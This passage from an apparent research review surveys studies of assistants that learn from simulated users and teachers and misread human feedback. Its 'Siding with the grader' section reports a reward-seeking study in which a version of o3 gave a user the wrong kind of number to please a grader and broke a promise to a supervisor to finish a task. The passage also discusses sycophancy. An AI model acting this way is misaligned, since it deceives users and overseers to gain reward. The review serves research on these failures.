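*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) compared training partners with new partners more systematically. In its simulations, a player has 50 rounds to earn as many points as possible from four slot machines, each of which gives one point with its own unknown probability. In each round the player requests a machine, and the assistant then uses either that machine or a different one. Only the player sees whether the machine gave a point, so the assistant has to infer which machines are good from the requests alone.

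There were six types of player:

- The *greedy* player asks for the machine with the best record so far 90% of the time, and otherwise for a random one.
- The *win-stay* player asks for the same machine again after a win and switches after a loss.
- The *Thompson* player asks for each machine as often as it seems likely to be the best.
- The *upper-limit* player favours machines that could still turn out well, with some randomness. Researchers have used it as a model of human behaviour.
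- The *Gittins* player follows a nearly optimal strategy.
- The *informed* player already knows the odds and asks for the best machine 90% of the time, and otherwise for a random one.

Chan and colleagues trained an assistant with each type and then tested it with all six. The table gives the number of points that each assistant added to what the player would have earned alone. (Someone who knew the odds could expect about 40 points in total.)

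| Actual player | Trained with greedy | Trained with win-stay | Trained with Thompson | Trained with upper-limit | Trained with Gittins | Trained with informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper-limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
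| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

Assistants helped the type of player they had trained with in five of six cases. When paired with a different type, they helped in 14 of 30 pairings and did harm in the other 16. Five of those 16 involved the Gittins player, which plays so well alone that even the assistant trained with it made things worse.

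The biggest loss, −3.95, came from pairing the greedy player with the assistant trained on informed players. An informed player requests the best machine first about 92% of the time, while a greedy player's first request is a guess that is right 25% of the time. If the assistant treats that guess as knowledge, it may keep using the same machine, and the player then won't see results from the others.

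Chan and colleagues prove that this can go wrong in a simpler game with two machines, a greedy player and an assistant that always uses the machine requested most often. The pair has some chance of settling on the worse machine forever. This adds to the earlier argument about self-perpetuating errors. An assistant that edits cover letters could keep its user from seeing the kind of letter she would have preferred, and her later feedback would then reflect what it had shown her.

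The win-stay player is weak, but her requests reveal the result of every round because she switches exactly when she loses. The assistant trained with her learned this and gained her 3.75 points, the largest gain in the table. The assistant trained on informed players treated the same switches as random slips and lost her 1.97 points.

Transfer also depended on direction. The assistant trained with greedy players raised the upper-limit player's score by 1.76 points, but the assistant trained with upper-limit players lowered the greedy player's by 2.20. So the difference between a new user's habits and those of the training partners isn't enough to predict whether an assistant will help. The assistant trained with greedy players helped everyone except the Gittins player, and Chan and colleagues left the explanation for future work. Knowing why might help developers choose training partners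 that prepare an assistant to help most users.

All of these players were simple programs. The study shows how much can depend on the training partner, but real users may not resemble any of the six.

### Learning from human remarks

The problem can also appear when the training partners are human. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, first recorded 104 pairs of people playing a game. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes but didn't know what the shapes were worth. The other could see the values and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. These players judged the robot's last trip ("Good job") in 63% of rounds, described what was valuable in 34%, and said where the robot should have gone in only 6%.

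The researchers trained a small neural network on these exchanges. The network received the words of the message and a count of what the robot had just collected, and it had to predict the values that only the teacher could see. They compare this to training a cleaning robot in the factory so that it can later adapt to its owner.

The network learned to interpret praise and criticism in light of what the robot had just collected, and to link words such as colour names directly to values, whatever the robot had done. But it failed on remarks that describe something bad, such as "I think Yellow is bad". Teachers rarely talked like that. They usually named what they liked, so a network could do well in training by taking any mention of a colour as a recommendation. If it did, a warning about yellow shapes would send the robot towards them. Sumers and colleagues conclude that the network would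 benefit from more data, which seems right if such remarks are merely rare, but more data from similar teachers wouldn't help if none of them talk that way.

The researchers then paired 148 new people with three artificial learners. The network earned 35.0% of the best possible score, and a hand-written program that took the sentiment of each remark literally earned 34.7%. The researchers also tested the program with two added rules of thumb about how people talk. One rule was that naming something without comment, as in "pink circles", means that it is good. The other was that whatever the teacher leaves out is probably not worth having. With these rules, the program earned 42.8%, close to the 44.3% earned by human learners, who could also see their scores.

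The network did better than the literal program when both learned from remarks pooled across many teachers, but not when they learned from one teacher at a time. Sumers and colleagues suggest that individual teachers' idiosyncratic styles, which average out in a pool, may throw the network off. A personal assistant may get all of its feedback about a user's wishes from one person, which is the harder case. But the network was tiny by today's standards and had only 388 rounds of real play to learn from, so a modern language model would surely interpret "Yellow is bad" correctly.

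### Choosing whom to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft assistant for a much larger problem than any of these, with more than 10^400 possible houses. To train it, they needed a program to play the user, and they compared eight. Two learned to build houses as efficiently as possible. Three imitated five volunteers, using recordings of 18 building sessions. The other three combined imitation with planning, so they acted like the volunteers but accumulated fewer errors. The table shows the best predictor of each kind, along with the other efficient builder.

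| Simulated user | Error in predicting real people's actions (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder, without planning | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficient builder, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

They trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated users and tested every assistant with all eight. Most assistants helped most users at least somewhat. The assistants trained with efficient builders did worst, and those trained with the combination of imitation and planning did best. Pure imitation predicted people's individual actions slightly better than the combination, but it built much more slowly than people do. How accurately a simulated user predicted the next action was therefore an imperfect guide to how good an assistant it would produce.

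Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination and tested the resulting assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times: once for practice, and then alone, with the assistant, with an expert human helper, and with a second AI that had learned by imitating a human helper. None of the helpers, including the human, was shown the plan of the house. Participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitator. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone.

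This is the strongest case against assuming that a learned interpretation will fail as soon as the partner changes. The assistant helped real people even though it had trained only with a simulated user based on five people. The task made interpretation easier, however, because a player who places a block almost always wants a block there. The study also lacks a count of how often the assistant inferred the wrong house, like the one Woodward and colleagues made for fruit, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap between the assistant and the human expert comes from misinterpretation.

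### What small worlds can and cannot show

The main advantage of these experiments is that the researchers assign the goal. They know that a participant wanted lemons, so they can be confident that an assistant collecting plums was wrong. With real users, researchers usually have to infer the goal from the same feedback the assistant uses.

The failure rates don't carry over to other settings. An assistant with two possible targets and ten steps has little chance to notice a mistake, while a chat assistant can ask the user. But there are far more ways to misunderstand someone's wishes for a cover letter than for a basket of fruit, and people's words show what they want less directly than their steps towards a lemon do. The agents in these experiments also began with little or no knowledge of people, unlike a language model.

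Researchers could still use the fruit game to test whether assistants pursue the wrong fruit more often with new partners. Woodward and colleagues had ten assistants and ten artificial principals, trained in separate runs. They say that agents from different runs are less compatible, but give no scores for such pairs. The test would be to swap the partners and count the games in which the assistant collects the wrong fruit throughout. Every principal would know the target and play competently, and the rules and rewards would stay the same. Only the signalling habits would differ, so a rise in such games would be hard to attribute to careless participants or poor teamwork.

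## Language-model assistants trained on simulated users and teachers

Unlike the agents that gathered fruit or cooked soup, a language model has already learned from a large amount of human conversation, so it might cope better when the person it serves differs from its training partner. That partner is now often another language model. A *user simulator* is a model that plays the user while developers train or test an assistant. A 2026 experiment measured how much the choice of simulator matters to real people.

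### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained their main assistants from the same small, 3-billion-parameter language model. Each simulated conversation had a purpose, a short summary of what a real user had once wanted from a chatbot. The simulator received the purpose but the assistant didn't, much as in an assistance game. After at most five exchanges, two other language models, which also received the purpose, scored the conversation for helpfulness. The assistant was trained on these scores by reinforcement learning. Each training run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

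Only the simulator changed between runs. There were four:

- The *basic role-player* was a language model with instructions to act as a human user. Most earlier work trains assistants this way.
- The *role-player with real openings* began with a real user's first message and then improvised.
- The *role-player with personas* also began with a real message, and sometimes took on a manner such as impatience or careless typing.
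- The *fitted simulator* was the same language model after further training on the users' side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. It also began with a real message.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person worked with two assistants at once for at least five turns, picking one of two side-by-side replies each turn and continuing the conversation from there. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the starting model (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training made no measurable difference to people's preferences. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% against the starting model (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the basic role-player's assistant.

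Suh and colleagues present their work as building on the similar result that Carroll and colleagues found in Overcooked.

A different group of language models also judged the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real chats. Against the starting model, the basic role-player's assistant won 55.4% of comparisons. Real openings raised this to 59.9% and personas to 61.3%, but the fitted simulator's assistant won 68.4%. WildBench draws on WildChat, which favors the fitted simulator, so the user study is better evidence even though its tasks were narrower.

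Using a stronger language model as the role-player didn't produce a significantly better assistant. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without behaving any more like an actual user. Enlarging the fitted simulator did produce a significantly better assistant, whose win rate against the starting model rose from 67.9% to 75.0% as the simulator grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

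### How much of the gain survives a new partner

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulator. The table shows most of the results as judges' scores out of 100. The second fitted simulator learned from later WildChat conversations, and no assistant trained with it.

| Tested with | Starting model | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
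|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The basic role-player's assistant scored 88.5 with its own partner and 72.9 with the fitted simulator. About half of this drop occurred because the fitted simulator is a harder partner, which withholds information and is often ambiguous. The starting model also scored 7.6 points lower with it. Relative to the starting model, the basic role-player's assistant gained 20.0 points with its own partner and 12.0 with the fitted simulator, so it lost 40% of its improvement.

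So the gains shrank but did not reverse. The averages could still hide a minority of conversations that went badly wrong, just as the fruit game's average would have hidden the wrong-fruit games if they had not been counted separately.

Transfer worked better in one direction than the other, as it had among the slot-machine players. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator gained 20.2 points with the basic role-player, which it had not trained with, matching the assistant that had. Suh and colleagues think the fitted simulator exposes an assistant to a wider range of behaviour. Their explanation agrees with the Bayesian account of meta-learning, in which an assistant can adapt to a habit only if it learned in training to treat that habit as possible.

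### Misreading people or writing worse letters?

The experiment includes most of what the argument about feedback requires, but the simulators differ from one another and from people in many ways at once, including what they ask for next, how much they reveal and how long their messages are. An assistant trained with a realistic simulator might learn to keep track of earlier details or sound less stiff without getting better at working out what someone wants.

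Some of the results do suggest that the assistant learned to interpret what users want. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator met more of the judges' criteria than the one trained with the basic role-player, and the largest differences were in creative writing (12.9 percentage points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). The differences in mathematics and coding were not significant. Suh and colleagues note that open-ended tasks depend on accommodating the user's goals over a conversation, whereas a coding problem tends to have a correct answer.

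The gap between the fitted simulator's assistant and the one trained on real openings also depended on the length of the conversation. It widened with each turn when both assistants talked to the fitted simulator, but hardly changed when they talked to the role-player. An assistant that misreads replies should fall behind in this way, since later turns depend on more replies, but so should one that merely writes worse when the conversation looks unfamiliar.

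The participants' explanations fit the second account better. They described the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as personal and natural, and the one trained with the basic role-player as thorough but often stiff and full of bullet points. People who wanted something short sometimes preferred the starting model. These are mostly complaints about style, and a person whose assistant had misunderstood her would probably have said so. The method may have hidden some misunderstandings, though, because each conversation continued from the reply the person preferred. An assistant that had misunderstood the person would then continue from its rival's better answer instead of its own.

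A small addition to the experiment could distinguish the two accounts. Each simulated conversation has a known purpose, so researchers could stop it halfway, ask the assistant what the user wants, and compare the answer with that purpose. If the assistant trained with the basic role-player named the wrong purpose more often with the fitted simulator, but wrote just as well once told the right one, it would be misreading the replies. Suh and colleagues have released their models and conversations, so the test would require no new training.

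These assistants are also tiny by current standards. A much larger model has already learned more about how people talk before this training begins, so it may gain less from a realistic simulator and may also be harmed less by an unrealistic one.

### How simulated users differ from people

If the training partner matters, so does the gap between simulated and real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by having 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The customer-service agent was always the same model. The table compares the people with one of the simulators, GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

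| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators tended to volunteer all the relevant details at once, where a real customer might give only a first name and say that she needed help with a return. When the conversation went badly, real customers complained, sometimes angrily, while the simulators were more likely to try something else politely, such as offering an email address instead. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people as customers and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

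Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index of how closely simulated users resemble people, on which 100 is a perfect match. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and more capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. When the researchers described the differences to one model and asked it to act accordingly, some of its habits became more human, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

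Most of these figures measure how often a customer sends a signal, not what can be inferred from it about the customer's wishes. As the example of "fine" showed, two people can use a word equally often and mean opposite things by it. A simulator could also be polite three times as often as people, but for the same reasons. The word lists behind the figures are crude, and the human customers were playing a part, with goals that someone else had written.

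In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o hedged when playing a customer, even when its instructions left no room for doubt, with remarks like "I think I might want to return this item, if that's okay". An assistant trained with this simulated customer could reasonably learn that hedging means nothing and process the return. It would then also process returns for real customers who hadn't made up their minds. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any assistants, so this is only a guess.

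GPT-5.1 and the participants rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than the participants did and expressed more willingness to use it again, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as completed. The automatic check that the benchmark uses as a reward matched the participants' judgments even less closely. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

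If an assistant learned from either source and then served people badly, that would be specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, because the feedback itself was wrong about what people thought. Simulated users can therefore cause two different problems. Their replies can teach an assistant habits of interpretation that don't suit real users, and their ratings can reward the wrong behaviour.

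Zhou and colleagues seem to contradict Suh and colleagues about fitted simulators. Four of the 31 models had been specially trained to act like users or to sound human, and they scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below most of the general-purpose models. One of the four was UserLM-8B, whose training recipe was used for the fitted simulator that had worked well. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent when it was supposed to play the user.

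The difference probably lies in the task. Zhou and colleagues blame these models' limited ability to follow complicated instructions, and the simulated customers in their study had long instructions. Suh and colleagues expected this difficulty because their simulator had learned from open-ended chat and received only a short statement of purpose. A simulator can apparently be realistic in one setting and very poor in another. A simulator that more closely resembles people is also not always more useful for training, as the Minecraft assistants showed.

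*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes a newer approach, training the simulator to produce a first-person evaluation of the assistant at each turn along with the user's next message. This could help researchers study how assistants misread feedback. If a simulated user says "fine" but separately records that she is disappointed, researchers can check which of the two the assistant responds to.

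### Learning from a teacher's corrections

The experiments with teachers are more encouraging. Cook and colleagues trained student models in conversation with a teacher that knew the answer, and found that the students' skill at using feedback carried over to several new situations. The students had at most four turns in training but kept improving for up to ten in tests. Training on competition mathematics also made them better at using a teacher's remarks about code, and training on code helped them with mathematics. In the code tests, the teacher based its remarks on the results of running the program rather than on a known solution.

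The hardest change replaced corrections with piecemeal information. A simulated "lazy user" gave the student one part of a problem at a time, although the student had trained only on complete problems. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved by the starting model and by two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Whole problem | Problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
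| Starting model | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Trained on single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Trained in conversation with a teacher | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Both kinds of training helped about equally with whole problems, so the extra six points on split problems came from better conversation rather than better mathematics. This is good evidence that a model can learn from one kind of feedback and then use another. However, the best student scored 24 points lower on split problems than on whole ones.

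Cook and colleagues also varied the teacher. They trained some students with a stronger model as the teacher, then tested all the students with the same weaker one. The choice of training teacher made little difference. The students therefore passed a test similar to the partner swap that would be so informative in the fruit game.

But the swap was an easy one, because all the teachers were language models with the same job of helping the student succeed. The lazy user was a language model too. A new fact about a mathematics problem also means much the same whoever supplies it, unlike a comment such as "fine", whose meaning depends on the speaker. None of these tests included a partner who was polite about a bad answer or who preferred hinting to speaking directly.

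The original training taught students to ask clarifying questions, but only slowly. Cook and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage in which students learned from conversations with useful questions written into them. Afterwards, the students made far fewer premature guesses on split problems and were more than five times as likely to ask for clarification. An assistant that asks such questions may discover that it has misunderstood a user, provided it also understands the user's answer.

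The companion paper by Klissarov and colleagues repeated the exercise with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before training, the model often ignored feedback. In one example, it repeated the same wrong answer after two detailed corrections and eventually stopped reasoning about the problem. After training on mathematics, it used the teacher's hints and changed its approach. It also improved in conversations about unfamiliar kinds of problems, and its score on language puzzles rose from 42 to 56.

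In the most relevant of the other tests, the model had to find out what a user prefers. Its score rose from 29.32 to 32.50 after training with a teacher, but fell to 27.40 after training on single answers. In a test of film recommendations, the score barely changed. Training on mathematics may therefore help a little with learning about people, but the evidence is weak.

In both papers, the conversation ends once the student gives a correct answer, so any further remark from the teacher during training means the problem is still unsolved. The student could learn to judge the content of each remark, or simply to change its answer whenever the teacher objects. Both strategies earn the same reward as long as the teacher knows the answer and never objects to a correct one.

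The two rules lead to different behavior when a real user is mistaken. A student with the simpler rule would give up a correct answer as soon as the user questioned it, and would do so fluently and helpfully. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but leave the question for future work. One could test this by having some teachers object to correct answers and checking whether students trained in the usual way keep those answers.

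Klissarov and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the teacher would say next. The model could then criticize and revise its own work, and it did better this way than with a teacher who knew the answers. It had learned an explicit model of how one teacher gives feedback. This is valuable when that teacher is a reliable critic of mathematics, but there is no particular reason to expect it to describe anyone else.

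### Generous users with bad manners

An early experiment varied users' manner while keeping their wishes the same, which few later studies have done. *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Simulated users followed a fixed policy, such as being selfish or altruistic, while an assistant built on GPT-4 watched them play. After each round of games, the assistant wrote down what it thought the policy was and then played by it.

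When users' language suited their policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after a single revision. When altruistic users were rude, the assistant moved towards their generous offers more slowly and still hadn't fully matched them after five rounds. It was similarly slow to match selfish users who flattered the other player.

This is a small version of the difficulty with the word "fine", since the users' tone conflicted with what they actually wanted. But the assistant could see every offer, so it had clear evidence of what they wanted and mostly followed it. It also didn't learn how to interpret rudeness from any training partner in the experiment. Only its written policy changed between rounds, so its expectations about manners must have come from GPT-4's original training. The experiments with reversed labels were similar in both respects.

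A second result shows a different kind of failure, in which the assistant interpreted the users' feedback well enough but did not apply what it had learned to a new currency. After learning a selfish policy from games played for dollars, it went back to generous offers, the default the researchers had set, when the players were dividing grams of medicine.

### Siding with the grader

An assistant can also understand what its user wants and still do something else because it expects a better score for doing so. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model noticed the conflict and answered 4.

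They call this *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. (A grader is whatever scores the model's work.) It is hard to detect in ordinary use, because the grader and the user usually want the same thing. The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded a certain coding style while users preferred the alternative. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The measure is

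gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap that it sides with users.

Both halves of the contrast are necessary. If the documents mentioned only the grader's preference and the model then adopted that style, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, calls this inference *belief transfer* and reports that it spoiled an early version of the experiment. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured a style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The model was still trying to please the leadership but was wrong about what they wanted, and the early experiment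 couldn't distinguish this from trying to please someone else.

When o3 believed that the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted another, versions from later in training sided with the grader more often. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool. When a late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When the two preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

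This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it predicted would earn reward, at least in tasks like these, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming problems. The method also has some trouble detecting loyalty to users. A model that the researchers had deliberately trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests, which Højmark and colleagues attribute mainly to that model's weak training.

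In the experiment with simulated users, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 12 points higher than the starting model when the fitted simulator was the partner, but real people had no preference between them. The judges that gave it the higher score had also scored it in training, so it may partly have learned what those judges score highly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant trained with the fitted simulator had the same judges and people did prefer it. But an assistant has little to learn about users from a cooperative partner that reveals everything, so producing what the judges favor may be the easiest remaining way to raise its score.

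Højmark and colleagues set aside models that are mistaken about what graders reward, reasoning that further training usually reduces such errors. This reasoning applies less well to mistakes about users, because further training with the same simulated partners would confirm them.

Researchers could also use invented documents to run the earlier test for misreading, which varies only the assistant's information about the user's habit. One copy of the assistant would be trained on documents saying that people who reply "fine" are usually satisfied, and the other on documents saying that they usually aren't. The grader's preferences would be the same for both. Training the model on this information makes it less likely to recognize the test than telling it about the habit directly. However, a negative result would be hard to interpret, because models in the original study didn't always recall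 the instilled facts during more complex tasks.

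## Studies of how people express what they want

Two people may give an assistant different feedback because they want different things, or because they express the same wish differently. An assistant that reads both people correctly can serve each in her own way, but one that learned to read only one of them may misread the other, even when they want the same thing. The debate over whose preferences AI should follow is about what people want. Leike and colleagues set that debate aside and consider an agent whose only user trains it herself. If someone else trained the agent, it may misread even a single user because she expresses her wishes differently from the person who trained it.

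### Two raters and a five-point scale

Suppose that Ruth and Tom rate the same two cover letters from 1 to 5.

| | Formal letter | Friendly letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 4 |
| Tom | 3 | 2 |

Tom may like both letters less than Ruth does, or he may like them just as much and mark two points lower. If each rating is the sum of how satisfied a person is and how generously that person marks, we can learn only the sum from the ratings. Having them rate a hundred more letters wouldn't help, because the gap would be two points under either explanation.

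The difference matters to an assistant that has to decide when to stop revising. Suppose Tom is simply a strict marker and the assistant learned from him alone. It has learned that a delighted person gives a 3, so it stops revising a letter when Ruth rates it 3, even though her 3 means the same as a 1 from Tom.

Asking people to choose between the letters removes this ambiguity, since Ruth and Tom would both pick the formal one. Developers often ask annotators for this kind of choice, but two annotators with the same taste may still choose differently if one reads carefully and the other judges by length. And a user working on a single letter usually makes one remark about it, without a second letter for comparison.

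Survey researchers call habits like Tom's *response styles*. Some people favour the ends of a scale, others favour the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. These habits can also differ between countries, which makes international ratings hard to interpret. The PRISM dataset of 2024, for example, contains scores that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to language models' replies. The participants wrote their own prompts, so a low score could reflect the topic, the person's taste or strict marking. Such data are valuable for studying what people want, but are only indirect evidence of how they express it.

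Researchers can separate what people want from how they express it by assigning the goal themselves. In several laboratory studies, all participants had to teach a simple agent the same task. If two participants responded differently to the same behaviour, they were expressing the same goal in different ways, unless one had misunderstood the task.

### What silence means

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked every participant to train a virtual dog to chase away rats by running towards them. Every two seconds a rat approached from one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. The trainer could then reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

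The researchers sorted training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the dog's correct runs and whether they responded to more than half of its mistakes. The table combines two studies of volunteers and three of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

| Trainer's habit | Usual response to a correct run | Usual response to a mistake | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
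|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The volunteers included members of online dog-training communities, where people commonly reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. In the first volunteer study, trainers with more experience of dogs were more likely to be reward-focused, so people's backgrounds can affect how they signal the same wish. The comparison between volunteers and paid workers is rougher, because the workers earned a bonus for success and the researchers left out the workers' least successful sessions. The categories also have a sharp cutoff, so trainers who respond to 49% and 51% of mistakes are classified differently.

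The right conclusion to draw from silence depends on the trainer's habit. Let m₊ be the probability that a trainer stays silent after a run she considers correct, m₋ the probability that she stays silent after one she considers a mistake, and e the probability that she misjudges a run. Silence then multiplies the odds that the run was correct by

((1 − e)m₊ + e m₋) / (e m₊ + (1 − e)m₋)

In one set of simulations, Loftin and colleagues set e to 0.05 and gave the reward-focused trainer m₊ = 0.1 and m₋ = 0.9. The factor is then 0.14/0.86, so silence is about six-to-one evidence of a mistake. For a punishment-focused trainer the two values are swapped, and silence is about six-to-one evidence that the dog was right. For a balanced trainer both values are 0.1, so silence isn't evidence either way.

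Each simulated trainer taught one of 192 possible behaviours in a grid. The table shows the average number of steps a learner needed to identify the right behaviour, depending on what it assumed about the trainer.

| Simulated trainer | Learner assumes balanced | Learner assumes reward-focused | Learner assumes punishment-focused | Learner infers the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 46.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 44.4 |
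| Reward-focused | 152.8 | 65.0 | Usually failed | 68.7 |
| Punishment-focused | 190.9 | Usually failed | 51.3 | 76.2 |

A learner that ignored silence identified the behaviour, but slowly. A learner that took silence to mean the opposite of what the trainer meant usually failed to identify it, because it counted uncorrected mistakes as successes or unrewarded successes as mistakes. This comparison is close to the partner swap that nobody has yet run in the fruit game, since the rows differ only in the trainer's signalling habit. But the trainers were programs, and the researchers wrote each learner's assumption about silence by hand.

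The learner that inferred the trainer's habit also did better with real people, learning the whole behaviour in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a learner that assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence. It worked out what a trainer's silence meant from situations where her explicit rewards and punishments had already shown the right action. An assistant could learn what a user means by "fine" in the same way, but only if the user also sends some signals that it already understands.

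What one trainer means by silence can also change during a session. In about 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer's habit changed between the first half and the second. One participant let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, but punished later ones. Early in that session, silence often followed a mistake, but by the end it was a sign the dog had got it right.

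Trainers gave feedback only about mistakes in 10 of 746 sessions, so the most damaging mismatch would have been rare. It may be more common among people who use chat assistants. Loftin and colleagues' participants were there to train the dog and could praise it with one click, whereas someone who receives a good cover letter from an assistant has little reason to write back. If annotators comment on everything and users write mainly to complain, an assistant will learn very little from its training about what users' silence means.

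### The same action, praised or punished

Feedback also depends on what people have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online workers teach another virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good". For two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight over the green squares, an "alright" dog took a safe detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour.

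Participants responded to each step on a scale from −50, for punishment, to 50, for reward. These are their responses to the first step of the third round, which was identical for everyone:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

The participants had the same goal and saw the same step, but they tended to reward it if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. Responses also varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations between 21 and 25 points.

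MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback follows the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the value of what the learner usually does. If the bad route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10, the detour has an advantage of +5 for a bad dog and −5 for a good one. This explains the change of sign. The model also predicts a neutral response when an alright dog takes its usual detour, but people clearly punished it. People seem to have judged the dog partly by its progress and partly by how far it still was from the goal. A learner that assumed only one of these standards would misinterpret some of the feedback.

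For an assistant, this means that the way a user gives feedback can change while what she wants stays the same. Annotators reviewing a weak early version of the assistant may praise a passable letter because it beats the last one, while a user accustomed to good letters may criticize the same draft. People may also praise good work less once they expect it, and an assistant that took the missing praise for disapproval would start changing what it was doing right. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER, an earlier algorithm for training robots, can unlearn a behaviour in this way when the trainer's feedback tapers off.

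### Rewards for what comes next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people used rewards to communicate something the learner had no way to interpret. Eighteen participants taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send a positive or negative message at any time and attach it to an object by clicking on the object. The instructions described these messages as feedback, and the learning algorithm applied them to what had just happened.

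Many participants used rewards attached to an object to suggest what Sophie should do next. The clearest cases are rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. An empty bowl on a shelf is not an achievement, so the participant must have been hinting that Sophie should pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such a reward at least once. For eight participants, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used.

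If Sophie had just put down the eggs when the participant rewarded the bowl, the algorithm wrongly credited putting down the eggs. Even so, 13 participants taught her the whole task, one failed, and a software fault interrupted the other four. Misreading the hints seems mostly to have wasted time, because they were mixed with a lot of ordinary feedback. Many participants also stopped attaching rewards to objects once they noticed it made no difference.

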